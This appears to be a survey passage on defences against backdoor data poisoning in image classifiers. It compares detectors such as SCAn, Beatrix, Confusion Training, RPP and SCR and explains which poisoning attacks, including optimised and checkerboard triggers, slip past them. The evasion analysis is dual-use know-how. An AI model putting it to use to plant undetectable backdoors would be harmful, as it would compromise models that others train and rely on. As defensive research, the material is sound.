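A trigger that works on every image tends to dominate the network's features. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that the trigger of a source-specific backdoor, which works only on images from certain classes, does not. The network must use the image's content as well as the trigger, so the features of poisoned images mix with those of clean ones.

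The detector SCAn assumes that a feature vector is the sum of two parts, r = μₜ + e. The first part, μₜ, is the same for every image in class t. The second, e, covers factors such as pose and lighting, and SCAn assumes that it varies in the same way in every class. Smiling, for instance, changes most people's faces in a similar way. The defender can therefore learn the covariance S of e from a small set of clean images and use it to examine any class.

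For each class, SCAn compares two explanations of the data. One is a single group with covariance S, and the other is two groups with different averages and the same covariance. It starts with a random split, then repeatedly recalculates the averages and reassigns the images. Finally, it measures how much better two groups fit than one. If the split is correct and the class has n images, the improvement works out as

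n × ε(1 − ε) × ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ.

With 5,000 images, 2% of them poisoned, and the averages and variances from the earlier example, this is 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 100 = 9,800. The last factor measures a shift relative to natural variation, the same kind of measure that the checkerboard trigger maximises in pixel space. With fewer poisons the product is smaller, so SCAn, like Spectral Signatures, gets a weaker signal. Splitting a clean class also improves the fit somewhat, so SCAn flags only classes whose improvement is far above the median for all classes.

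Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 backdoored networks on traffic signs and 320 on CIFAR-10 for each kind of attack. They set each detector to find 95% of the poisoned classes and counted how many clean classes it also flagged. Against ordinary patches, neither Activation Clustering nor SCAn flagged any clean classes. Against source-specific backdoors, Activation Clustering flagged 77.5% of the clean traffic-sign classes and 21.1% of the clean CIFAR-10 classes, while SCAn flagged 0.15% of the clean traffic-sign classes and none of the clean CIFAR-10 classes. Mislabelled poisons made up about 2% of the dataset in these attacks.

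SCAn also detected a Hello Kitty overlay at opacity 0.2, as well as 70 Poison Frogs images among pictures of dogs. The Poison Frogs test had only two classes, dogs and fish, so it gives little evidence of whether SCAn would pick out the right class from many.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, studied triggers that differ from image to image. They argue that SCAn fails against these because the poisoned images can have nearly the same average features as clean ones. Their detector, Beatrix, also measures which features occur together. In a convolutional network, each channel produces a map of how strongly it responds at each position in the image. For every pair of channels, Beatrix multiplies the two maps position by position and adds up the products. The sums form a table called a Gram matrix.

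Suppose two channels respond at two positions in an image with strengths (2, 0) and (0, 2). Both have an average of 1, and the sum of their products is 2 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0. In another image, both channels respond with (2, 0), so the averages are still 1 but the sum is 4. A detector that uses only averages cannot distinguish these images, but one that uses the Gram matrix, which contains these sums, can. Beatrix repeats the calculation with the responses raised to higher powers, which emphasises the strongest ones.

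Beatrix uses about 30 clean images per class to decide what is normal. For each entry in the matrix, it finds the median and the typical distance from the median. It then scores an image by adding up how far its entries fall beyond ten times that distance from the median. To find the poisoned class, it compares the flagged images in each class with the rest, without assuming that either group follows a bell curve.

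The table gives F1 scores for how well three detectors identified poisoned classes. The F1 score combines the share of poisoned classes that a detector flagged with the share of flagged classes that were poisoned. A perfect score is 100.

| Detector | Fixed trigger, traffic signs | Fixed trigger, CIFAR-10 | Varying trigger, traffic signs | Varying trigger, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 92.5 | 79.1 | 11.1 | 42.1 |
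| SCAn | 96.2 | 91.4 | 36.9 | 47.1 |
| Beatrix | 96.8 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 90.9 |

Almost all of Beatrix's advantage over SCAn was against varying rather than fixed triggers. The CIFAR-10 result for varying triggers comes from only ten backdoored networks. Beatrix found all ten poisoned classes and wrongly flagged two clean ones. Ma and colleagues also used an attack in which the attacker trains the trigger generator and the victim's network together, which requires far more control than poisoning a dataset.

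### Poisons that fit in with their class

Most of these experiments used mislabelled images, which differ from the rest of their class because they carry the trigger and show a different kind of object. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues found that the features of poisoned fours, fives and sixes lay close to those of ordinary fours, fives and sixes. In a clean-label attack, a bird with a trigger and the label "bird" shares most of its features with other birds, so only the trigger can separate it from them. The check that retrains the network without the suspect group may then fail completely, because the new network would probably classify the removed birds as birds, and the group would pass.

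Poisons with correct labels can still be detected, as SPECTRE's results on Turner and colleagues' poisons show. Those poisons are detectable because they make the network rely heavily on the trigger. Hidden-trigger poisons are harder to find. Spectral Signatures missed most of them in tests by Saha and colleagues, who attribute the failure to the lack of separation between the poisons and the rest of the target class.

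Optimisation also helps an attacker use fewer poisons; 25 can be enough for Narcissus. In the two-feature example, 25 poisons at a distance of 10 in a class of 5,000 would add only about 0.5 to the variance of the second feature, compared with 9 when 10% of the class was poisoned. Even after whitening, such a small increase could be hard to distinguish from the irregularities of real data. The checkerboard trigger has the same advantage without optimisation, because it needs only 20 poisons.

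A very small trigger can make detection difficult even when the poisoned images are mislabelled. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* gives the example of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, which leaves poisoned and clean images poorly separated in feature space. Hayase and colleagues likewise found that clustering failed to stop this attack, even with 500 poisoned images.

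### A backdoor without a clear second group

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that every detector has to assume something about the data or the attack, since otherwise nothing defines what counts as a poison. An attacker who knows the assumption may be able to violate it. The early papers on these detectors were fairly optimistic. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who controlled only the data to evade Activation Clustering, and Tran and colleagues described spectral signatures as a barrier to designing backdoors.

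Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that this was possible for separation in feature space. They designed two attacks that alter only the training data, one using an overlay and the other using patches. They compared these with six existing attacks on CIFAR-10, each using 150 mislabelled or clean-label poisons (0.3% of the dataset). The table gives the percentage of poisons that each detector removed, averaged over three runs, for the two new attacks and four of the existing ones.

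| Detector | BadNets patch | Ordinary overlay | Turner and colleagues | Varying trigger | New overlay attack | New patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 98.0 | 53.8 | 94.4 | 87.8 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| Activation Clustering | 100 | 0 | 33.3 | 30.6 | 0 | 0 |
| SCAn | 99.1 | 0 | 66.7 | 62.9 | 0 | 0 |
| SPECTRE | 100 | 96.4 | 100 | 99.8 | 6.9 | 0 |

All six existing attacks left visibly separate groups, and SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisons in each. The new attacks had much lower silhouette scores, 0.11 and 0.09 compared with 0.26 or more for the existing ones, and no detector removed more than 13.3% of their poisons. Before any defence, the new overlay attack succeeded 76.5% of the time and the new patch attack 97.5%. After the researchers cleaned the data with each detector and retrained the network, the overlay attack still succeeded at least 62% of the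 time and the patch attack at least 93%.

Activation Clustering and SCAn failed to remove any poisons even from the ordinary overlay attack, which was not designed to avoid detection. Averages such as 33.3% and 66.7% over three runs suggest that these two detectors tend to find either nearly all the poisons or none, depending on whether they flag the class. An average can therefore make them look more dependable than they are in a single use.

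Qi and colleagues showed that a backdoor does not have to produce clearly separate groups, but their poisons still differed somewhat from clean images. They found this difference by using their knowledge of which images were poisoned to fit the best dividing line in feature space. Their attacks also became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisons, because so many copies of the trigger taught the network to respond strongly to it. But using fewer poisons was not enough to hide an ordinary attack. SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poisons in an overlay attack that used only 50.

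### Reading every layer

Most of these detectors examine a single layer near the output. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues found that the last hidden layer worked best on MNIST and thought earlier layers might only add noise. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) found in *FLARE* that the most useful layer depends on the attack. They studied all-to-all attacks, which relabel each poisoned image as the next class, and untargeted attacks, which give poisoned images random labels. With a BadNets patch and an all-to-all attack, the poisoned images were separate from the clean ones in the early and middle layers but much less so in later layers. When the trigger was a slight warping of the image, most layers showed no clear separation.

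Their detector, FLARE, therefore collects unusual responses from every layer. For each channel, it uses the mean and variance that the network recorded during training to calculate how likely each response is, and keeps the lowest likelihood. For example, if a channel with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 responds to an image with 0.5, −0.2 and 4, the normal densities are about 0.35, 0.39 and 0.0001, so FLARE keeps 0.0001. The printed formula omits the square in the normal curve, probably by mistake, since without it only responses far above the mean would look unusual, not those far below it. FLARE joins the values from all channels and layers into one long vector for each image, then compresses it.

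FLARE next divides the whole dataset into two groups instead of searching each class separately. This suits all-to-all attacks, in which every class contains poisons and there may be no clean class to compare against. But the network's later layers separate the classes, which could split the clean images into many groups. FLARE therefore discards layers from the end of the network, one at a time, until the clean images form a single group.

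FLARE decides which group is poisoned by gradually raising the density that images must have to count as a group. A group's stability is the density at which it breaks up minus the density at which it first appears. If two groups both appear at a density of 2, and one breaks up at 10 and the other at 3, their stabilities are 8 and 1. FLARE flags the more stable group, assuming that poisoned images stay close together because they share a trigger, while clean images separate into their classes. Unlike SCAn and Beatrix, it needs no clean images.

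Hou and colleagues report that FLARE was effective against 22 attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, including all-to-all and untargeted ones, and that it withstood attacks designed to defeat it. The 22 appear to be variants of eight basic attacks, and neither of Qi and colleagues' attacks is among them. Only one of the eight, Turner and colleagues', keeps the labels correct. The main tests poisoned 10% of the dataset, or 5,000 images on CIFAR-10. That is more than thirty times as many as Qi and colleagues used and 250 times as many as the checkerboard needs, so the results are little evidence of how well FLARE detects attacks that use only a handful of poisoned images.

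## Detectors that watch training or altered inputs, and which poisons they catch

A backdoor can change how a network behaves without the poisoned images forming a separate group in feature space, so some detectors measure the network's behaviour instead. They record how quickly the network learns each image, change training so that poisons stand out, or alter an image and check whether the network's prediction changes. Each method relies on a property that most poisons have, and can miss poisons that lack it.

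### Poisons that the network learns early

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss during training. The loss always fell faster on the poisons than on the clean images, because the trigger is an easy shortcut, whereas many clean images are hard to classify. For six attacks, the loss on the poisons was close to zero after two epochs. It fell more slowly for the sine wave, feature collision and another optimised attack.

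A defender cannot simply remove the images with the lowest loss, because the network soon fits many clean images too. When the trigger was a patch, only 26% of the 500 images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs were poisons. Li and colleagues widened the gap by changing what the network minimises during those epochs. For an image with loss L, this becomes

sign(L − 0.5) × L,

where the sign is 1 if L is above 0.5 and −1 if it is below. Training lowers a loss of 0.8 as usual but pushes a loss of 0.3 back up. The loss on most clean images therefore stays near 0.5, while the loss on the poisons falls too fast for the rule to hold it there. With this change, all 500 of the images were poisons.

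Deleting the 500 images is not enough, because 4,500 poisons remain. When Li and colleagues deleted them and retrained the network, the attack still succeeded every time. Anti-Backdoor Learning instead uses these images in the last phase of training, raising the loss on them while lowering it on the rest of the data, to break the link between the trigger and the target class. On CIFAR-10, this cut the average success rate of ten attacks from 97.7% to 7.7% without reducing clean accuracy. A blended trigger still succeeded 16.2% of the time, perhaps because clean images can contain similar patterns.

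The method also worked when only 1% of the images were poisons, but that is still 500 images, the same number the method isolates. Li and colleagues found that the loss on patched images fell more slowly at lower poison rates, so the method's main signal weakens as poisons become rarer.

### Changing the training to expose poisons

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), several of whom had designed attacks to defeat feature-space detectors, proposed a new detector in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. They point out that most detectors train a network normally and hope that the poisons will leave a trace. But the defender controls the training, and a network used only to find poisons does not have to be accurate.

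Their method, Confusion Training, starts with a network trained on the suspect dataset. It continues training on that dataset together with a small set of clean images that have random wrong labels. Each step minimises

(L₁ + (λ − 1)L₂)/λ,

where L₁ is the loss on a batch from the suspect dataset, L₂ is the loss on a batch of mislabelled clean images, and λ sets their relative weight. If λ is 10, the mislabelled images count nine times as much. Clean birds now carry every label except "bird", so wings no longer help the network predict the label. The false labels change at every step, which prevents the network from memorising them. None of these images contains the trigger, so the link between trigger and target class survives. The defender then flags any training image whose given label the network still predicts.

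The method repeats this several times, each time discarding the suspect images with the highest loss, which are mostly clean. Suppose 150 of 50,000 images are poisons. If each round halved the dataset without discarding any poisons, the poisons' share would rise from 0.3% to almost 10% after five rounds, and the network would learn the trigger more strongly. The defender needs about 250 to 2,000 clean images for CIFAR-10, but does not have to label them.

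Qi and colleagues tested Confusion Training against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10. It found at least 96% of the poisons in each attack and flagged at most 3.5% of the clean images. It found every poison from Turner and colleagues' attack and from the sine wave attack, so correct labels alone did not hide the poisons. It also found 96% of the poisons from the two attacks designed to avoid separation in feature space.

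SPECTRE removed 90.2% of the overlay poisons here, compared with 6.9% in the earlier test of those two attacks. One likely reason is that Qi and colleagues used a standard ResNet-18 here. They found that the overlay attack leaves much clearer groups in that network than in a far smaller ResNet-20.

ASSET trains the network to lower the loss on a small set of verified clean images while raising it on the suspect dataset. Clean images in the suspect dataset resemble the verified ones, so these two objectives largely cancel out for them. Nothing in the verified set resembles the trigger, so the loss on the poisons can rise freely. ASSET therefore relies on the network being able to treat poisons differently from clean images of the same class.

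PoisonSpot (2025), designed to detect clean-label attacks, tracks how each training image changes the network's most sensitive parameters. It compares these changes with those from verified clean images and gives each image a score, where a value near 1 is suspicious. The method assumes that a poison pushes the parameters in an unusual direction even if its label is correct.

### Altering the image or the network

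A strong trigger usually determines the network's answer whatever else is in the image, so the answer should stay the same under changes that would alter it for a clean image. SCALE-UP tests this by brightening the image, multiplying every pixel value by 2, 3 and so on and capping the results at 255. Its score is the fraction of brightened copies that keep the original answer, so four out of five gives 0.8, and a high score suggests a trigger.

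PSBD instead alters the network with dropout, which switches off neurons at random. This tends to shift the network's predictions towards other classes, but less for triggered images than for clean ones. PSBD therefore relies on the backdoor still working when some neurons are off.

FREAK checks for unusual sensitivity instead of unusual stability. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from coarse ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. FREAK changes the strength of these waves and measures how the network's score for its chosen class changes. It flags an image if the score's response is unlike those recorded for clean images. It was designed for triggers made of fine detail.

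Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, used random noise. Their detector first trains a network on the suspect dataset, then adds noise to each image and measures how much the class probabilities change. Its score is the average of

‖p(x) − p(x + ε)‖∞,

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x, ε is the noise, and the double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest change in any one probability. If noise changes the probabilities from (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) to (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), the largest change is 0.50. For a triggered image it might be only 0.02. RPP averages three noisy copies and flags images with unusually low scores.

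The defender decides which scores are unusually low by calculating the same score for 100 clean images and using the sixth lowest as the threshold. A new clean image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so its chance of being among the lowest six is 6/101, or about 5.9%. This limits the average false positive rate however the scores are distributed.

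### What RPP's certificate covers

Lin and colleagues describe RPP as certified because they also state a condition under which it is guaranteed to find a poison. The trigger's size must be at least

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Size here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and σ is the strength of the noise. The network gives the triggered image a probability p of belonging to the target class, and q is an upper limit on that probability for the noisy image without the trigger. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Lin and colleagues use the detection threshold as an estimate of ζ.

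However, they prove only the converse, that any poison RPP finds must have a trigger at least this large. Suppose σ is 1, p is 0.99, q is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.3, which makes R about 1.8. For a trigger of size 1, the proof shows that noise must change the probabilities by at least 0.60, so RPP will miss the poison. For a trigger of size 3, it shows only that the change is at least 0.03. The actual change could be 0.1, which RPP would flag, or 0.9, which it would not. A defender would also need to know the trigger and the target class already to calculate R for a suspect image.

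The limit on false positives holds only if the inspected clean images are like the 100 used to set the threshold. The false positive rate stayed within the limit when Lin and colleagues drew both groups from the same pool of 1,000 clean images. In their main tests on CIFAR-10, the rate was 5.9% for a patch attack and 19.6% for Narcissus. The network had been trained on the inspected images but probably not on the 100 others, so its outputs on the inspected images may have been more stable. This would cause extra false positives, but it does not explain why the rate was about three times as high for Narcissus as for the patch attack.

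### Optimised and cheap poisons in the same comparison

Lin and colleagues tested RPP and 12 other defences against ten attacks. The table shows some of their results for CIFAR-10 with classes of equal size. Each cell gives the percentage of poisons found, followed in brackets by the percentage of clean images wrongly flagged. Anti-Backdoor Learning is included as a detector and scored on the images it isolates. IBD-PSC resembles SCALE-UP but amplifies some of the network's parameters instead of the pixels.

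| Detector | Patch | Blended overlay | Sine wave | Sleeper Agent | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 93.1 (5.6) | 91.8 (4.9) | 61.0 (20.1) | 61.3 (5.1) | 12.1 (8.5) |
| Activation Clustering | 97.8 (2.8) | 96.4 (5.7) | 78.9 (10.4) | 45.6 (17.9) | 9.3 (26.7) |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 86.4 (3.9) | 90.2 (10.3) | 85.1 (8.3) | 20.3 (1.7) | 1.8 (2.8) |
| Confusion Training | 93.9 (8.7) | 95.2 (6.3) | 92.0 (19.6) | 82.1 (11.2) | 22.1 (17.5) |
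| ASSET | 89.9 (17.8) | 83.1 (16.0) | 86.7 (20.0) | 52.9 (15.4) | 92.1 (4.3) |
| SCALE-UP | 100 (19.3) | 77.1 (20.1) | 98.8 (32.3) | 45.1 (8.5) | 67.3 (19.5) |
| IBD-PSC | 99.4 (4.5) | 97.9 (5.1) | 87.2 (10.4) | 69.0 (9.5) | 93.1 (24.7) |
| RPP | 98.5 (5.9) | 98.8 (6.1) | 98.5 (3.2) | 95.0 (16.2) | 96.1 (19.6) |

Narcissus, which computes its trigger by optimisation, defeats the first four detectors in the table. Activation Clustering does worse than chance, flagging 26.7% of the clean images but only 9.3% of the poisons. The trigger pushes images into the target class, so the poisons probably lie well inside it. This may also explain why Confusion Training fails. If the trigger imitates the features of real birds, giving real birds random labels weakens the trigger as well.

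ASSET finds more of the optimised Narcissus poisons than of any cheap poison in the table, with fewer false alarms. The results are reversed for Sleeper Agent, which is also optimised. Confusion Training finds 82.1% of its poisons and ASSET only 52.9%. Detection therefore depends on what the attacker optimised and which property the detector measures, and optimisation does not make poisons harder to catch in general.

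The patch and the overlay are also poor comparisons for Narcissus, because those attacks normally change the labels. The sine wave is a better comparison, since Lin and colleagues class it as a clean-label attack, and most of the detectors still find it far more easily than Narcissus. Part of that difference may come from the number of poisons. Lin and colleagues made sure that every attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, but did not state how many poisons each one used. Narcissus can reach that rate with 25, whereas a sine wave usually needs hundreds.

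The false positive rates also matter more if Narcissus uses few poisons. With 25 poisons in CIFAR-10, ASSET would find 23 of them and flag about 2,100 clean images. RPP would find 24 and flag about 9,800 clean images, nearly a fifth of the dataset.

Rival methods may do somewhat better than the table suggests. In Qi and colleagues' tests, Confusion Training found every poisoned image from the patch, overlay and sine wave attacks and flagged at most 1.6% of the clean images. Lin and colleagues measured detection rates of 92% to 95% for it, with false positive rates of 6% to 20%. The attack settings may have differed, and methods often do best when their designers test them.

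Real datasets seldom have classes of equal size, and most of these detectors do much worse when the sizes differ. When Lin and colleagues made the target class 100 times as large as each of the other nine, Activation Clustering found 21.2% of the overlay poisons and Confusion Training found none. RPP found 79.9%, with a false positive rate of 16.3%. It did better because it judges each image separately, while the other two depend on patterns across a class or the whole dataset. Its detection rate for Narcissus still fell to 67.4%.

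RPP also depends on the network having learned the backdoor. When Lin and colleagues stopped training after 20 epochs instead of 100, RPP found 88.1% of the patch poisons instead of 98.5%. They also tried two attacks designed to weaken RPP's signal. On classes of equal size, RPP still found 99.7% of the poisons when the attack used smaller triggers and 90.0% when it included some deliberately ambiguous poisons.

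### Results against the checkerboard

The checkerboard trigger needs no optimisation, yet nearly every defence tested against it failed. The table gives detection results as percentages from *Checkerboard*, for 20 poisons in CIFAR-10 and 520 in IN-100. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Detector | Found, CIFAR-10 | False positives, CIFAR-10 | Found, IN-100 | False positives, IN-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
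| Spectral Signatures | 0 | 15 | 0 | 19 |
| FLARE | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Confusion Training | 0 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| ASSET | 25.0 | 38.53 | 11.21 | 25.67 |
| PoisonSpot | 5.0 | 73.84 | – | – |
| IBD-PSC | 2.7 | 5.15 | 1.5 | 1.98 |
| FREAK | 49.05 | 13.86 | 30.08 | 6.79 |

There were only 20 poisons, of which ASSET flagged five (25%) and PoisonSpot flagged one (5%). Both methods flagged a larger share of the clean images than of the poisons, so choosing images at random would have worked better. PoisonSpot also needed more than 100 GB of memory on CIFAR-10, and the researchers could not run it on IN-100.

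FREAK and IBD-PSC inspected images given to the trained model, so their figures are for triggered test images, not training poisons. FREAK did best, as its focus on fine detail would suggest, but still missed half the triggered images on CIFAR-10. The researchers think the trigger was too faint to produce the strong reaction FREAK relies on.

Beatrix and SCAn, which look for a poisoned class, also failed. Both flag a class that scores above about 7.4. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned class scored 1.30 with Beatrix and 0.48 with SCAn, and both scores were lower on IN-100.

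After Anti-Backdoor Learning, the attack still succeeded 97.63% of the time on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell from 94.24% to 91.37%. The poisons had similar or higher loss than clean images, so the method isolated and unlearned clean images instead of poisons. On IN-100, the attack still succeeded 84.39% of the time.

Methods that inspect the finished model did no better. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class and flags a model if one is unusually small. It scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10, well below the threshold of 2, probably because it favours small patches and the checkerboard covers the whole image. MM-BD, which checks for a class that the network can predict with unusual confidence, found nothing suspicious on either dataset. BARBIE, which compares how strongly the classes dominate the network's features, flagged 2% of the backdoored models and 7.3% of the clean ones.

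Attempts to repair the model also failed. After further training on clean images with a method called FT-SAM, the attack still succeeded 94.81% of the time on CIFAR-10. In Yu and colleagues' tests, further training on clean images had removed eight other clean-label backdoors.

### The trigger or the number of poisons

Some of these methods would struggle to find only 20 poisons, whatever the trigger. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates 1% of the dataset and then unlearns it. On CIFAR-10 that is 500 images, so at least 480 of them would be clean even if the method ranked the images perfectly. ASSET processes the dataset in small batches, and Lin and colleagues note that it struggles when many batches contain no poisons. With 20 poisons in 50,000 images and batches of 128, about 95% of batches would contain none.

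The IN-100 results are harder to explain this way. The 520 poisons make up 40% of the target class, far more than most feature-space detectors have needed in other tests. Spectral Signatures still found none, and neither Beatrix nor SCAn flagged the class. Anti-Backdoor Learning also failed, although it isolates about 1,300 images on this dataset, enough to include all 520 poisons.

The trigger's faintness probably explains part of this. In Lin, Zhao and colleagues' study of trigger intensity, weakening a watermark was enough to hide nearly all the poisons from a detector based on how quickly the network learns each image. Confusion Training may fail against the checkerboard for a similar reason, since the researchers suggest that the random labels mask such a weak signal.

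Correct labels also matter, because adding the checkerboard to a correctly labelled image does not necessarily make the image quicker to learn or separate it from the rest of its class in feature space. IN-100 may add to the difficulty, because its photographs vary more and the network classifies only 70% of clean test images correctly. Natural differences within a class could therefore hide the trigger's effect.

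These results do not show that the checkerboard pattern itself is unusually hard to detect. *Checkerboard* does not report how the same detectors perform against another trigger of equal strength with equally few poisons, or against the checkerboard with 500 poisons on CIFAR-10. ASSET detected 92.1% of Narcissus poisons in Lin and colleagues' tests and 25% of checkerboard poisons in *Checkerboard*, but the two sets of tests may have used very different numbers of poisons. Lin and colleagues did not test RPP on the checkerboard, so it is unknown whether the network's predictions on these poisons are stable enough under noise for RPP to detect them.

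## Detectors that compare suspect images with verified ones

A detector that uses only the suspect dataset can mistake unusual clean images for poisons. White birds on snow, for example, may form a separate group within their class even though nobody planted them. A few trusted images help by showing how much clean images normally vary, and several detectors, such as Beatrix and RPP, already use them this way. A defender can also compare each suspect image directly with verified ones, or with its neighbours in the dataset if the labels are trustworthy.

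### Trusting the labels

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes the nearest-neighbour defence that Aghakhani and colleagues tested against Bullseye Polytope. Deep k-NN relies on labels instead of verified images. It removes an image if its label is not the most common one among its k nearest neighbours in feature space. This suits feature collision, where the attacker gives a frog picture the features of an airplane. Most of the picture's neighbours are then airplanes, so Deep k-NN removes it even though its label, "frog", is correct.

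The defender has to make k large enough for clean images to outnumber poisons in each neighbourhood. If five poisons surround an airplane and k is 3, a poison's neighbours could all be other poisons. If k is 11, at most four of them can be, and the other seven are probably airplanes. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the number of images in a class, which does not require knowing how many poisons there are. If k is much larger, neighbourhoods include images from other classes, and the method removes clean images.

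On CIFAR-10, Deep k-NN removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and all 510 Convex Polytope poisons, along with 0.6% and 4.3% of the clean images, respectively. None of the attacks succeeded afterwards. However, the features came from networks that Peri and colleagues had trained on clean images, so the defence relied on a trusted network as well as trusted labels.

The defence began to fail when the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the others, because too few clean neighbours surrounded the poisons. Duplicating the smaller class's images until the classes were equal in size restored nearly perfect results. In one of Aghakhani and colleagues' tests, stopping Bullseye Polytope completely required more than 150 neighbours and also removed 45 clean images.

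Comparing labels exposes a poisoned image only if its features resemble those of another class, and gradient matching does not require this resemblance. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* that Deep k-NN lowered the success rate of gradient matching only from 25% to 21%. A Narcissus poison should escape even more easily, because its trigger makes it more typical of its own class.

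### Dropping images with isolated gradients

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman's own defence, EPIC, needs no verified images and compares gradients instead of labels. They first looked for the smallest set of poisons an attack needs to succeed. With gradient matching against a network trained from scratch, 8% of the 500 poisons were enough. Bullseye Polytope, used against a victim who retrained only the last layer, needed about 90% of its poisons. They argue that small pixel changes can rarely make an image's gradient match the target's across a whole network, so most gradient-matching poisons never become effective.

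Effective poisons have gradients unlike those of other images in their class. They also differ from one another, because each poison started from a different picture. EPIC uses this isolation to detect them. Every few epochs, it picks representative images in each class to minimise the total distance from every image's gradient to that of its nearest representative. It then drops any representative that no other image is assigned to. For example, if the gradients are the single numbers 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0, and EPIC picks two representatives, the best choices are 1.1 and 5.0. The image at 5.0 represents only itself, so EPIC drops it.

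EPIC cut gradient matching's success rate from 45% to 1%, but clean accuracy fell by about five percentage points. It cut Sleeper Agent's success rate from 79% to 12%, with a drop in clean accuracy of about six points. When only the last layer was retrained, EPIC cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 86% to 1% without losing accuracy.

EPIC can also discard a great deal of clean data. In the tests reported in *SAGE*, EPIC removed 19,400 to 20,200 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images when defending against gradient matching. These included fewer than 60 of the 500 poisons, whereas removing the same number of images at random would have caught nearly 200. The attack's success rate still fell from at least 75% to at most 10%, perhaps because EPIC caught the few poisons that mattered, as its designers intended. But losing about two fifths of the dataset is a serious drawback for the defender.

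### Rebuilding each image from clean ones

Yang, Huang and colleagues designed SCR to separate a trigger's effect from normal variation. The defender trains a network on the suspect dataset and computes feature vectors for all the suspect images and for a set of verified clean ones. SCR then rebuilds each suspect image's vector h as a weighted average of the vectors h₁ to hₘ of verified images with the same label. It chooses the weights a₁ to aₘ that minimise

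‖h − (a₁h₁ + … + aₘhₘ)‖² + λ(a₁² + … + aₘ²).

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The second term makes SCR less likely to rely on just one or two images. The remainder is whatever the average cannot reproduce.

Suppose two verified bird images have features (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), and two suspect ones have (1, 3, 2) and (3, 1, 2). If we ignore the second term, the best weights for the first suspect are 0.25 and 0.75, which rebuild it as (1, 3, 0) and leave a remainder of (0, 0, 2). The best weights for the second suspect are 0.75 and 0.25. Its features differ from the first's, but it leaves the same remainder, which no weighting of the verified images can reproduce.

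A clean image can also have a large remainder, because a few dozen birds cannot represent every clean bird. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many remainders share. In each class, it fits one group of remainders centred on zero and another centred on a shift u. It examines the class further only if u is unusually long compared with the shifts in other classes. It then scores each image in that class by how far its remainder extends in the direction of u. In the example, both suspects score 2.

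The verified images also set the threshold. SCR rebuilds each one from the others, scores it in the same way, and flags suspect images that score above

average + t × s × √(1 + 1/m),

where s is the standard deviation of the m verified scores and t is a multiplier that grows as m shrinks. If the verified scores average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, then 30 verified images give a threshold of about 1.35, and SCR removes both suspects. With only five, the threshold is about 2.15, and it keeps them.

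Yang, Huang and colleagues tested SCR with 30 verified images per class. The table gives average percentages over all the attacks on each dataset. SAM-Beatrix is a version of Beatrix that changes the training to strengthen the backdoor's traces.

| Dataset | Attacks tested | Poisons found | Clean images flagged | Poisons found by the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 99.71 | 1.96 | 85.95 (SPECTRE) |
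| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 99.87 | 0.43 | 68.82 (SAM-Beatrix) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 9 | 99.81 | 0.23 | 87.00 (Confusion Training) |

SCR found at least 98% of the poisons in every test, while each of the eight other detectors missed more than a fifth of them in at least one test on each dataset. It found 98.6% of the poisons from Qi and colleagues' overlay attack on CIFAR-10, which they designed to avoid separation in feature space. It also found at least 99.9% of the poisons from an attack whose trigger differs from image to image. It removed nothing from unpoisoned datasets. After the researchers removed the flagged images and retrained the networks, the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average.

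Subtracting the average of the verified images, instead of rebuilding each image separately, lowered the share of poisons found to 91% on CIFAR-10, 77% on CIFAR-100 and 44% on Tiny-ImageNet.

### The limits of SCR's tests

The false positive rates look low partly because they are calculated over the whole dataset. On CIFAR-100, a rate of 0.43% means that SCR flagged about 210 clean images. If SCR examined only the target class, as it did in the one case the researchers describe in detail, all 210 came from a class with roughly 500 clean images, even though the threshold should flag only about 1% of them. The researchers attribute this to SCR fitting the direction u to the suspect images, which raises their scores in that direction above those of the verified images. When they made SCR examine every class, it flagged between 47% and 63% of all clean images.

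Losing so many clean images lowered the retrained networks' accuracy on the target class by only two to four percentage points, compared with networks trained after removing just the poisons. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

The choice of attacks is a more serious limitation. Every attack had to succeed more than 80% of the time. This avoids testing detectors on backdoors that the network never learned, but it also excludes backdoors that work half the time, which are still dangerous and may leave weaker traces. The requirement also leaves BAAT as the only clean-label attack included in the averages for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

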